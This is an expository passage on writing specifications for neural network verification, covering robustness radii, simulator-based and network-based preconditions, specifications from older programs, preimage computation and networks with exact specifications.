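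*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) questions the same radius, 8/255, for CIFAR-100. It describes successful attacks within this radius that seem to change the class of the image itself. The note agrees with Bartoldson and colleagues that some changes in the classifier's label at this radius are not failures, but it calls its measurements preliminary.

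For now, other obstacles matter more to verification at 8/255. The network in the 2026 competition had a certified accuracy of about 35%, far below 90%. But if a box contains an image with a different true label, the specification for that box is wrong, and better networks and verifiers won't fix it.

### Why no single radius suits every image

In the two-pixel example, the largest safe radius is half the difference between the pixels. This is 0.15 for (0.7, 0.4), 0.4 for (0.9, 0.1) and 0.01 for (0.52, 0.5). A radius of 0.1 for all three would be too large for the last image and needlessly small for the second.

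Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of digits easier to turn into each other than others. For L∞ changes, they always paired a 1 with a 7 or a 4. They warn that setting one radius for a whole dataset may be difficult.

Sometimes no radius is right even for a single image. One of their examples is an ImageNet photograph labelled "tennis ball" that also contains a strawberry. A nearly imperceptible change to the whole picture has an L2 size of 24.3, while removing the tennis ball has an L2 size of 23.2. Any L2 radius that allows the imperceptible change also allows removing the ball.

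A slight change to every value in an image can have about the same L2 norm as a large change to a small area. Suppose the image has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. A change of 24.3 spread evenly over all of them alters each by about 0.06. A change of 23.2 could alter about 2,150 values by 0.5 each, which is 1.4% of the image and could be a small ball. Jacobsen and colleagues concede that the case is ambiguous, because the strawberry was in the photograph from the start, but "tennis ball" is plainly the wrong label once the ball is gone.

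Specifications for two images with different labels contradict each other if the images are no more than 2ε apart. The radius ε must therefore be less than half the smallest distance between any two differently labeled images in the dataset, which is easy to check with a program that measures every such pair. A radius below this limit may still be too large, because the dataset may not contain the closest image of another class.

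Bartoldson and colleagues propose that attacks should produce only images that still fit their label. As a precondition for a handwritten 7, this would be

```
{ |x − c| ≤ ε  and  x still shows a 7 }
```

It would remove the fault completely, but a verifier needs a formula for "x still shows a 7".

### How little of the input space the boxes contain

Other critics of local robustness object that the boxes are too small. The set of all possible MNIST images is a cube with 784 dimensions and sides of length 1. A box with radius 0.1 has sides of length at most 0.2, so its share of the cube's volume is at most

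```
0.2^784  ≈  10^−548
```

Putting a box around each of the 60,000 training images multiplies this share by 60,000, which still gives less than 10⁻⁵⁴³. The real share is smaller, because most boxes extend partly outside the range of valid pixel values. Even at radius 0.3, the 60,000 boxes together fill less than 10⁻¹⁶⁹ of the cube.

One could reply that almost all of the cube is noise, whose label doesn't matter. Cordeiro and colleagues use the term data manifold for the inputs that a network will encounter in operation, which are usually a small part of the input space. They argue that specifications should cover only these inputs, because there is no reason to require any particular behaviour elsewhere.

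This reply means that volume is the wrong measure, but it also shows how crude the boxes are. They are full of images covered in static, which few cameras or scanners would produce. They may also miss most of the images on the manifold, and people can measure whether they do.

### New images outside the boxes

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) report in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that specifications defined as boxes around MNIST's training images verify 0% of its test images, while specifications based on which ReLUs are active verify up to 84%. They call the box specifications overfitted because these describe only the known examples.

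*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) gives L∞ distances from one image of a handwritten 1. The closest of 6,000 training images of a 1 is 0.5294 away, while an image that the network mislabels is only 0.2 away. The paper calls this an intrinsic limit of the specifications, not of the verifiers.

Better training could remove the mislabelled image at radius 0.2, but it could not allow boxes large enough to reach from one of these 1s to the other. Those boxes would need a radius of at least 0.5, and every box that large contains the image whose pixels are all exactly 0.5, since no pixel value between 0 and 1 differs from 0.5 by more than 0.5. A box around one of these 1s would therefore share this grey image with an equally large box around an 8, and no network can label it both 1 and 8.

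The distances are so large because, even when two people's 1s look almost the same, a slight difference in slant makes some pixel white in one image and nearly black in the other.

*Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) acknowledges this compromise. The goal is to verify a property for all "reasonable" inputs, but the paper finds no usable definition of a reasonable input to a digit recogniser. It uses boxes around test images instead, assuming that anything close to a valid image is also reasonable. This assumption does not cover reasonable images that lie further away.

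Supporters of local robustness can argue that the boxes don't need to contain new images. If a verifier proves the specification for 66% of a random sample of test images, about 66% of new images from the same source should also be correctly labelled and robust. This is a fair use of certified accuracy and makes the 0% figure a weaker objection, but the estimate has the same limits as any other estimate from a test set.

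One can measure the coverage of a set of specifications by collecting new images from the setting where the network will be used and finding the distance from each to the nearest reference image with the same label. The proofs cover the fraction of these images whose distance is within the specified radius.

### Whether a formula can say that an image contains a pedestrian

A precondition that admitted exactly the right images would avoid both faults. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) give the example of a self-driving car whose network should detect every pedestrian in any image that contains one, whatever the weather, light or camera angle. The precondition is then "x contains a pedestrian", but they point out that there is no exact description of what a pedestrian looks like. Any handmade description would be tedious to build and still incomplete.

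Their second argument, from Bollig, is that anyone with such a specification would not need the network. To state that the network found all the pedestrians, the specification needs their number and positions, and a formula that computed these from the pixels would already be a perfect detector. Geng and colleagues agree that writing a proper specification on the inputs is no easier than programming a solution to the task. Seshia and colleagues are slightly more cautious and do not quite call it impossible.

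The caution is justified, because the right answers can exist even if nobody can write them as a formula. Only finitely many digital images of a given size are possible, so in principle a table could list the right answer for each. But the entries would still have to come from human judgement, and people would disagree about some of them, such as a cyclist pushing a bicycle or a photograph of a poster that shows a person.

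A second network could replace the formula. A verifier could then check whether the first network reports a pedestrian whenever the second one does. This specification would be precise, but it would include every mistake the second network makes.

One could also define the precondition by what is in the street, since whether a person stood in front of the camera does not depend on anyone's opinion of the photograph. But, as with the emergency brake, nobody has a formula for the images that such a street can produce, except inside a simulator. Seshia and colleagues derived constraints on a network's inputs from requirements on the whole vehicle, but they describe them as guidance on where to look for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network.

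### What partial specifications can exclude

Partial specifications avoid the need for a complete definition by describing only some of the things that a network should or shouldn't do. Albarghouthi gives the example of a network that reports which objects in a picture are on top of which others. It should never report that A is on B, B is on C and C is on A:

```
{ true }  r ← f(x)  { not (A on B  and  B on C  and  C on A) }
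```

This specification covers every image, including noise, and needs no definition of A, B or C. To rule out a failure, the author only has to describe it. But the specification requires little else, so a network that never reports any object on top of another meets it.

Specifications of this kind have found real faults. Property 8 of ACAS Xu revealed a difference between a network and the table it was meant to reproduce, and a brightness specification would expose the classifier that confuses vertical lines with dark images. Both examples depend on someone including the right inputs in the specification. Albarghouthi mentions that light vandalism can make a vehicle miss a stop sign. A few stickers change a small part of the image greatly, so they fall outside an L∞ box with radius 8/255. A specification that lets a patch of the sign take any colour would include them.

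Some failures are hard to anticipate. Girard-Satabin and colleagues describe a fatal accident in which the camera of a partly self-driving car failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. They think a human tester would have difficulty inventing such a case because it combines particular light with a particular driving situation. A contrast specification around a photograph of a white truck might have revealed the problem, but someone would first have had to choose that photograph.

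The objection about pedestrians and the case for partial specifications are therefore compatible. No list of partial specifications is equivalent to "the network detects pedestrians", but each one can rule out a failure that matters. Seshia and colleagues add that some misclassifications matter more than others, so the list should start from what would harm the system around the network.

### Whether specification is harder than verification

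Albarghouthi writes that he and a number of others in the field consider specification harder than verification, meaning that the hard part is asking the right questions. He makes this remark about ACAS Xu, where he thinks choosing properties takes an expert on collision avoidance, and even the expert may miss unusual cases.

The history of that benchmark supports him. The developers had to examine the counterexamples to find out that property 2 was wrong and the networks' advice was acceptable. Verifiers have become far faster since 2017, but a faster verifier would not have revealed this.

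Whether specification or proof is harder for image classifiers depends on what counts as specification. Local robustness can be written in one line, but proving it has taken years of work on algorithms. Proofs also remain the harder part for many relational specifications and for networks with exact floating-point arithmetic. But better verifiers would not bring the second handwritten 1 into the box around the first, or restore the right label to the 727 photographs that Bartoldson and colleagues rejected. If specification includes making sure that the formula matches what was meant, the evidence from images supports Albarghouthi's view that specification is harder.

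### Reviewing one robustness specification

Suppose that a company wants a network to read handwritten digits on scanned forms, and that an engineer proposes this specification for an MNIST image c of a 7:

```
{ |x − c| ≤ 0.1  and  0 ≤ xi ≤ 1 for every pixel }
r ← f(x)
{ class(r) = 7 }
```

**Is the precondition satisfiable?** The reviewer deletes the negated postcondition from the query and runs the verifier, which should return "sat" and an image, because any allowed image now satisfies the query. "Unsat" would mean the precondition allows no image, perhaps because c uses a scale from 0 to 255. The reviewer should also display the returned image. If it looks like a 7 with faint static, the pixel scale is probably right.

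**Would a constant network pass?** A network that always answers 7 meets this specification. Changing the postcondition can't exclude this network without also rejecting good ones, because 7 is the right answer for every image the precondition is meant to allow. The reviewer therefore has to judge a set of specifications with reference images of all ten digits, and check that each one requires the correct label rather than just the label the network predicts.

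To check whether people agree on the label at the extremes, the reviewer follows Jacobsen and colleagues and finds the closest images of other digits, moves each pixel of c towards them by up to 0.1, and asks several people to label the results mixed in with unmodified digits. People should still agree on most 7s, because a white stroke can darken only to 0.9 and a black background can brighten only to 0.1, which leaves the stroke clearly visible.

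Faint strokes are the exception. If the top bar of the 7 has a brightness of only 0.15, it can fall to 0.05 while the background rises to 0.1. The bar is then darker than its surroundings, and people may well read the digit as a 1. The radius for this image must therefore be below 0.075, half the contrast between the bar and the background.

**Does the set contain the changes expected in use?** The reviewer lists what can happen to a form and works out the largest change to any pixel. The table is for an original digit with black pixels next to white ones.

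| Change | Largest change to a pixel | Allowed at radius 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Scan slightly too bright or too dark | 0.08 | Yes |
| Contrast reduced by 15% | 0.075 | Yes |
| Digit shifted by a quarter of a pixel | 0.25 | No |
| Digit shifted by one pixel | 1 | No |
| White speck on the black background | 1 | No |
| A 7 in someone else's handwriting | Often more than 0.5 | No |

The reviewer can keep the specification for scanners with uneven lighting or noise. Increasing the radius to include the shifts would also admit images of other digits, so the shifts need separate specifications. Single specks and small whole-pixel shifts produce so few images that the company can run the network on all of them. Shifts by fractions of a pixel need a precondition with the distance as a parameter. The reviewer has no formula for other people's handwriting, so the company has to rely on test accuracy,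 measured on forms its own customers filled in.

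## Obtaining specifications that nobody can write by hand

Nobody has a formula that describes other people's handwriting or pedestrians, but a precondition doesn't have to be written by hand. Researchers have obtained specifications from simulators, second networks, older programs and the tested network itself. Anyone who uses such a specification has to trust its source.

### Describing the scene instead of the pixels

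Suppose a camera with two pixels watches a lamp, which can stand anywhere from p = 0 on the far left to p = 1 on the far right. The first pixel reads 1 − p and the second reads p. The correct label is A if the lamp is in the left half, so a specification can refer to the lamp's position:

```
{ 0 ≤ p < 0.5 }  r ← f(1 − p, p)  { class(r) = A }
```

The two-pixel network meets this specification because x1 − x2 = 1 − 2p is positive for every allowed p. The position determines the correct answer, so nobody has to label an image.

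Turning p into pixels is an example of what Seshia and colleagues call rendering. If the precondition allows only small changes to one scene, such as moving a lamp at 0.3 by up to 0.1, the specification describes semantic robustness. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, cover every scene of interest instead. They specify a set S of states of the world, an observation process g that gives the images each state can produce, and a function λ that gives the correct answer for each state:

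```
{ s ∈ S,  x ∈ g(s) }  r ← f(x)  { |r − λ(s)| ≤ e }
```

If two states produce the same image but have different correct answers, the postcondition applies to both, so no network can have a small error on that image.

Their example is a camera above a straight road. The state consists of the camera's sideways offset, from −40 to 40 units of about 5 centimetres, and its viewing angle, from −60 to 60 degrees. A network estimates both numbers from an image of 32 × 32 pixels. Yang and Rinard's program, Tiler, bounds the error in five steps:

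1. It divides the states into tiles, each 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees.
2. It finds the range of correct answers in each tile, for example an offset from 10.0 to 10.1.
3. It calculates the darkest and brightest value that each pixel can take while the camera is anywhere in the tile. These ranges form a box.
4. A verifier finds the lowest and highest output of the network for that box, for example 9.8 and 10.4.
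5. Tiler takes the largest possible difference between output and correct answer, which is 10.4 − 10.0 = 0.4 in this example.

There are 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 tiles, and the fourth step took about 15 hours on 40 processors. This proved that the offset error never exceeds 12.66 units, or about 63 centimetres, and the angle error never exceeds 7.13 degrees. For 99% of the states, the offset error is below 2.65 units. Most of the large errors are real, since test images from inside the tiles produced offset errors of up to 9.12 units.

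Smaller tiles give tighter bounds but take longer to check. Even a perfect network gets an error bound as large as the tile, because Tiler compares the whole range of outputs with the whole range of correct answers. The number of tiles also multiplies with each new property of the scene. Adding the camera's height, divided into 100 steps, would bring the total to 96 million tiles, and the calculation would take about two months.

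Girard-Satabin and colleagues proposed a similar specification for driving simulators in the same year:

> for all s in S, Φ(s, f(g(s))).

Here g is the simulator, and s contains all its settings, including the number and positions of the pedestrians. The property Φ can therefore require the network to report every pedestrian. Unlike Tiler, which uses g only to calculate boxes, this method includes the simulator in the formula that the solver checks. This avoids the extra images that a box includes, but the solver has to handle every operation in the simulator. A realistic simulator may have thousands or millions of settings, and the proof of concept was a toy version of a car's perception network.

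### The gap between simulated and real images

All these proofs concern images that g can produce. In Yang and Rinard's scene the sky has a brightness of 0, so the top half of the image must be completely black in all 960,000 boxes, which excludes any photograph taken in daylight.

Small differences between the perfect camera and a real one also matter. If the real camera's first pixel registers only 90% of the light, it reads 0.9 · (1 − p). With the lamp at 0.48, the pixels are 0.468 and 0.48, so the two-pixel network answers B although the lamp is on the left. The proof for the perfect camera is still correct, but it does not apply to this camera.

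One remedy is to make the defect part of the state:

```
{ 0 ≤ p ≤ 0.45,  0.9 ≤ k ≤ 1 }  r ← f(k · (1 − p), p)  { class(r) = A }
```

This specification holds because the first pixel is at least 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 and the second is at most 0.45. It covers every camera whose first pixel registers between 90% and 100% of the light, but it leaves out lamps close to the middle.

An engineer could also measure the gap by taking photographs from known positions and counting how many lie in the box for the right tile. Yang and Rinard point out that it is easy to check whether an image lies in one of their boxes. The error bound applies to the photographs that lie in the right box, even if the simulator would never produce exactly the same pixels.

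The competition's MetaRoom and vehicle-distance benchmarks have more realistic scenes, but someone still has to show that their images resemble those from the real camera.

### A second network as the condition

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use a second network, g, to decide which images a specification is about. Their example is a driving network f that has to slow down for stop signs. They train g to recognise stop signs and then require

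```
{ true }
r ← f(x);  t ← g(x)
{ t = yes  implies  r = decelerate }
```

The condition on t is in the postcondition because it refers to an output. But it works like a precondition, since an image for which g outputs "no" can't violate the specification.

Xie and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou to accept several networks at once. They tested a simpler version of the property, "if g recognises class c, then f answers c", on ten kinds of German traffic sign and on the ten MNIST digits. They trained new networks five times for each class. The traffic sign images had only 16 × 16 pixels, f had three layers of 12 ReLUs, and g had three layers of 5.

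Marabou proved the property for every pair of traffic sign networks. For the digit networks, it found counterexamples in every case but one, which timed out. Xie and colleagues think the traffic sign proofs succeeded because the images have low resolution. But the precondition is "true", so each proof covers every possible image, including noise, and it would be surprising for two separately trained networks to be this consistent. The property might instead hold vacuously because g never outputs "yes". Using the verifier to search for an image that g recognises would settle this, but Xie and colleagues report no such check.

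### Whether the second network makes the argument circular

Bollig argues that anyone with a complete specification wouldn't need the network. This argument applies only partly to g, the network that defines stop signs. Anyone with a good enough g could put it in the car, but it couldn't replace f, because recognising a stop sign is a smaller task than driving.

A more serious problem, as with the pedestrian detector, is that the specification includes g's mistakes. If both networks miss the same snow-covered signs, a proof will not reveal the error. If g detects a sign where there is none, the verifier may return a counterexample in which f correctly did not brake.

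Xie and colleagues call it crucial to train g on different data from f, and they also recommend a different architecture. They don't discuss circularity directly, but these measures make shared mistakes less likely. Such mistakes are still possible; for example, both sets of photographs may lack snow. Xie and colleagues also suggest that regulators or testing organisations could supply networks like g. This would make it clear who is responsible for the definition of a stop sign, but the definition could still be wrong.

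Verification also limits how good g can be. The verifier has to analyse both networks together, so g must be small, but recognising stop signs reliably takes a large network. The g in the experiment had 15 ReLUs.

The method is more convincing as a way of finding images for a person to check. A counterexample is an image on which the two networks disagree, and a person can decide which network is right. For example, the two-pixel network and the version with 0.98·x2 disagree about (0.495, 0.5). If that version serves as g and the correct label is A only when the first pixel is brighter, then g mislabels this image, so the specification is wrong.

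A second network can also exclude noise. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it usually does this badly for inputs unlike its training data. Xie and colleagues therefore limit a specification to images that an autoencoder reproduces with an error of at most ε in any pixel. When they required digit classifiers to be confident in their answers, the counterexamples found without the autoencoder were often random noise, and none looked close to a real digit. The two examples they show with the autoencoder are much more like digits. But an autoencoder that learns to copy every image exactly would exclude no noise, so the autoencoder needs to be tested too.

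### Patterns of active neurons

Geng and colleagues derive the precondition from the ReLU activations of the tested network. They run the network on the training images of one class and record which ReLUs almost always output a positive number and which almost always output 0. The precondition requires each of these ReLUs to do what it usually does and does not constrain the others. The postcondition is that the network outputs the label of that class.

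In the two-pixel network, the first ReLU is active for most images of an A and the second is not, which gives

```
{ x1 − x2 > 0  and  x2 − x1 ≤ 0 }  r ← f(x)  { class(r) = A }
```

This precondition constrains which ReLUs are active, not how far an input is from a reference image. Two handwritten 1s with very different pixel values can still activate the same ReLUs, so the patterns could cover up to 84% of MNIST's test images. In 2024, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* looked for patterns that fix as few ReLUs as possible, because fixing fewer ReLUs admits more images. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express such preconditions.

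It is less clear whether a precondition taken from a network can be used to check that same network. The network can fail the specification, because the label comes from the training data and the verifier can find an image that has the pattern but gets another label. However, the precondition depends on how the network processes an image, and that processing may be what is wrong.

Suppose that the correct label is A whenever x1 > 0.9·x2. The two-pixel network then mislabels the 5% of images with x1 between 0.9·x2 and x2. The pattern for A is still "first ReLU active, second inactive", since 91% of the images that are really A have it, and the pattern for B is the reverse. Both specifications hold, and together they cover every image except ties. But the mislabeled images are really A and have the pattern for B, so the proof of the specification for B guarantees that the network gets them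 wrong.

These specifications are best seen as proofs that the network behaves consistently on a large set of images. They can't be used to compare two networks, because each network has its own patterns, and retraining changes them. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason to take specifications from outside the network.

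### Rules from older programs

Chaudhary and colleagues study networks that replace programs written by engineers. One such network, Pensieve, sets the quality of a streamed video by picking one of six bit rates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second, for each four-second piece. Older programs do the same job. One bases its choice mainly on how many seconds of video the player has in reserve, and another plans ahead with a model of the connection. Engineers have used both for years, so the programs' choices are evidence of what is reasonable.

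The method, SpecTRA, needs only records of what the older programs did. It divides the possible inputs into cells and keeps the cells for which it has enough records from every program. For each cell it collects all the bit rates that any of the programs chose. If one chose 300 and the other 750, both are allowed. It discards cells where every bit rate is allowed, groups neighbouring cells with similar choices, and draws the smallest box around each group. One of the 30 specifications for Pensieve is

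```
{ 4.0 ≤ reserve ≤ 5.0,
  2.8 ≤ last download time ≤ 6.6,
  2.8 ≤ second-to-last download time ≤ 6.6,
  5.4 ≤ third-to-last download time ≤ 9.2 }
r ← f(x)
{ r = 300 or r = 750 }
```

All the inputs shown are in seconds. The player has little more than one piece of video left and downloads are slow, so a high bit rate could interrupt playback. A person can check this reasoning, but can't do the same with a pattern of ReLUs. The postcondition excludes only choices that none of the older programs made in the recorded cases, so the programs don't have to agree.

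Chaudhary and colleagues gave the 30 specifications to the verifier α,β-CROWN, with a limit of ten minutes each. The last column of the table shows how often each network satisfied the specifications in recorded test cases that met at least one of the preconditions.

| Version of Pensieve | Proved | Refuted | No answer | Obeyed in test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 20 | 5 | 99% |
| Medium | 2 | 22 | 6 | 97% |
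| Large | 1 | 28 | 1 | 98% |

Some violations are clearly bad decisions. In one, found by a separate attack on the large network, the player had only one piece of video buffered and the last download had been slow. The network chose the highest bit rate, while the simpler of the two older programs chose the lowest.

Other violations may be due more to the specifications than to the networks. The older program that plans ahead satisfied the specifications in only 87% of the test cases they covered, less often than any of the three networks. It did no better on the records from which SpecTRA had generated the specifications, probably because the boxes can include cells where the program made a different choice. A refutation therefore doesn't show that a network is less reliable than the programs it replaces.

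In a second application, SpecTRA generated only one specification for Aurora, a network that controls how fast a computer sends data. The specification allows the sending rate to rise or fall but not to stay exactly the same. This forbids very little, because Aurora's output is a real number and is almost never exactly 0. Even so, the verifier ran out of time on all three versions.

Anyone using this method has to trust the older programs, but engineers introduced the networks to do better than those programs. A strict specification could forbid an improvement, so Chaudhary and colleagues describe their specifications as guidance rather than strict requirements.

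### Calculating the precondition from the postcondition

The preimage of a set of outputs O is the set of all inputs x for which f(x) is in O. If O is the set of outputs that meet a postcondition, its preimage is the set of inputs that meet the weakest precondition.

For the two-pixel network and the label A, we can work backwards through the layers:

```
A > B
ReLU(x1 − x2) > ReLU(x2 − x1)
x1 − x2 > 0
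```

The preimage of label A is the half of the unit square where x1 is greater than x2. We can also use it to check requirements about proportions. Local robustness fails on the box of images within 0.2 of c = (0.7, 0.4) in each coordinate, but about 97% of the box lies in the preimage, so the weaker requirement "at least 95% of these images get the label A" holds.

For larger networks, an exact calculation has to consider every combination of active and inactive ReLUs separately, because the network is a simple weighted sum only while the combination stays the same. An ACAS Xu network has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore calculates one set inside the preimage and another that contains it, both made up of separate pieces with flat sides. Every input in the inner set meets the postcondition, and every input outside the outer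 set breaks it.

PREMAP first replaces each ReLU with straight lines that bound it from above and below. In the two-pixel network, d = x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1. In this range, ReLU(d) is never below d, and ReLU(−d) is never above (1 − d)/2. Subtracting gives

```
A − B  ≥  d − (1 − d)/2  =  1.5·d − 0.5
```

The right-hand side is at least 0 when d ≥ 1/3, so all images with d ≥ 1/3 are certain to have A ≥ B. They make up 22% of the square, less than half of the preimage. PREMAP then divides the square into parts and calculates new lines for each part, which fit better because d has a smaller range within each part.

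| How the square is divided | Images proved to have A ≥ B | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | x1 − x2 ≥ 1/3 | 22.2% |
| At x1 = 0.5 | x1 − x2 ≥ 0.2 on the left, ≥ 0.25 on the right | 29.5% |
| Where the ReLUs switch, at x1 = x2 | x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 50% |

The last division gives the exact answer because every ReLU is either always active or always 0 in each half. Dividing by ReLUs is also more practical for images, since halving the range of each of 784 pixels would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. PREMAP uses random samples to estimate which part has the largest gap and divides that part next. The samples affect only the order in which parts are divided, so the result is still a proof. A later version by Zhang and colleagues needed on average about half the computing time to reach the same precision.

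Their example is a network that assigns a car to one of four parking lots from its position in a 2 × 2 square. The first lot is the unit square in one corner. Before any division, the outer set for this lot has an area of about 1.39. This set already proves that the network never assigns a car to the first lot if either coordinate is above 1.25.

A calculated precondition describes what the network does, so its triple holds however bad the network is. Someone still has to compare the precondition with what the network should do. A drawing is enough to make that comparison for the parking lots, but for an image classifier the precondition is a list of regions in hundreds of dimensions, which nobody can read.

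Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024), in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, avoid this by calculating a separate condition for each input value. They work backwards from a postcondition such as "the output is at least 0.95" and reverse each layer with a least-squares formula. Most layers cannot be reversed exactly, so the resulting conditions may not guarantee the postcondition. For example, the usual least-squares formula turns x1 − x2 ≥ 0.1 into x1 ≥ 0.05 and x2 ≥ −0.05. The input (0.5, 0.6) meets both of these conditions, but its difference x1 − x2 is −0.1.

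Ahmed and colleagues use these conditions to warn of possible errors rather than to prove correctness. They tested 29 networks on tables of data about patients, houses and bank customers, and flagged a prediction as doubtful if the input violated too many conditions. The number of violations correlated strongly with the number of wrong predictions (0.88).

### Tasks with an exact specification

Some tasks have a complete specification from the start. A card number is valid if its digits pass the Luhn check, a fixed calculation, and a calendar determines the day of the week for every date. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) study networks for 15 tasks, most of which have such a specification. Given a description of the task in ordinary language, a language model writes a short program that sets every weight without training the network. Bhattacharjee and colleagues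 then try to prove that the network gives the right answer for every input.

Their proofs apply to the network as it runs, including rounding. Most of the weights are whole numbers or short binary fractions. If the terms in each sum are small enough, 32-bit arithmetic represents every intermediate result exactly, and the order of the additions doesn't matter. Running the network on every input is then a proof. The Luhn check has 10¹⁶ inputs, too many to run, but the network's internal sums can take only 145 combinations of values. Checking these took a tenth of a second.

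They proved 12 of the 15 networks exact. One of the 12, which calculates the day of the week, first needed a correction because the language model had written a constant as 4 instead of 5, which made every answer a day off. A thirteenth network calculates income tax to within $1.90, and the last two tasks have no exact answer.

The shortest-path network shows what a proof can add to tests. Its input is a graph, a set of points joined by edges with whole-number lengths from 1 to 5, and it calculates each point's distance from a starting point. It stores a closeness c for each point, initially 4,096 for the starting point and 0 for all others. In each round, it subtracts the length of the connecting edge from each neighbour's closeness, and a point's new closeness is the largest of these results and its own current value. The point's distance is then 4,096 − c.

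This network passed the tests that Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran when it was written. But closeness can't fall below 0, so the network reports every distance above 4,096 as 4,096. On a path with edges of length 1, the first wrong answer comes at the 4,097th edge. With edges of length 5, it comes at the 820th edge, where the true distance is 4,100. Running the network confirmed both predictions.

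The proof covers graphs of any size. It first checks that a single update is correct for every possible pair of values, about 17 million in all, and then extends this to any number of rounds by induction. For a graph with n points and at least n − 1 rounds, the result is

```
{ distance from the start to v ≤ 4096 }  r ← f(graph)  { r_v = distance to v }
```

For these graphs, this is the weakest precondition because the network is wrong for every larger distance. It is short enough to read, unlike the preimage of an image classifier. A program that uses the network can treat an answer of 4,096 as a warning.

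Bhattacharjee and colleagues also made up 30 new tasks with random rules, such as calendars with weeks of five to ten days. For 25 of them, the language model's first attempt was provably exact. The other five were tax schedules, for which the networks were within $0.11 of the correct tax at every whole dollar. The researchers concede that an ordinary program is simpler when the rule stands alone, and recommend such networks mainly for hardware that runs only networks or for systems that combine exact and trained parts.

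Even an exact specification must be translated from ordinary language into something a computer can check. For the 30 new tasks, the same session wrote both the task descriptions and the reference solutions. If a reference solution implements its description incorrectly, a network with the same error will pass.
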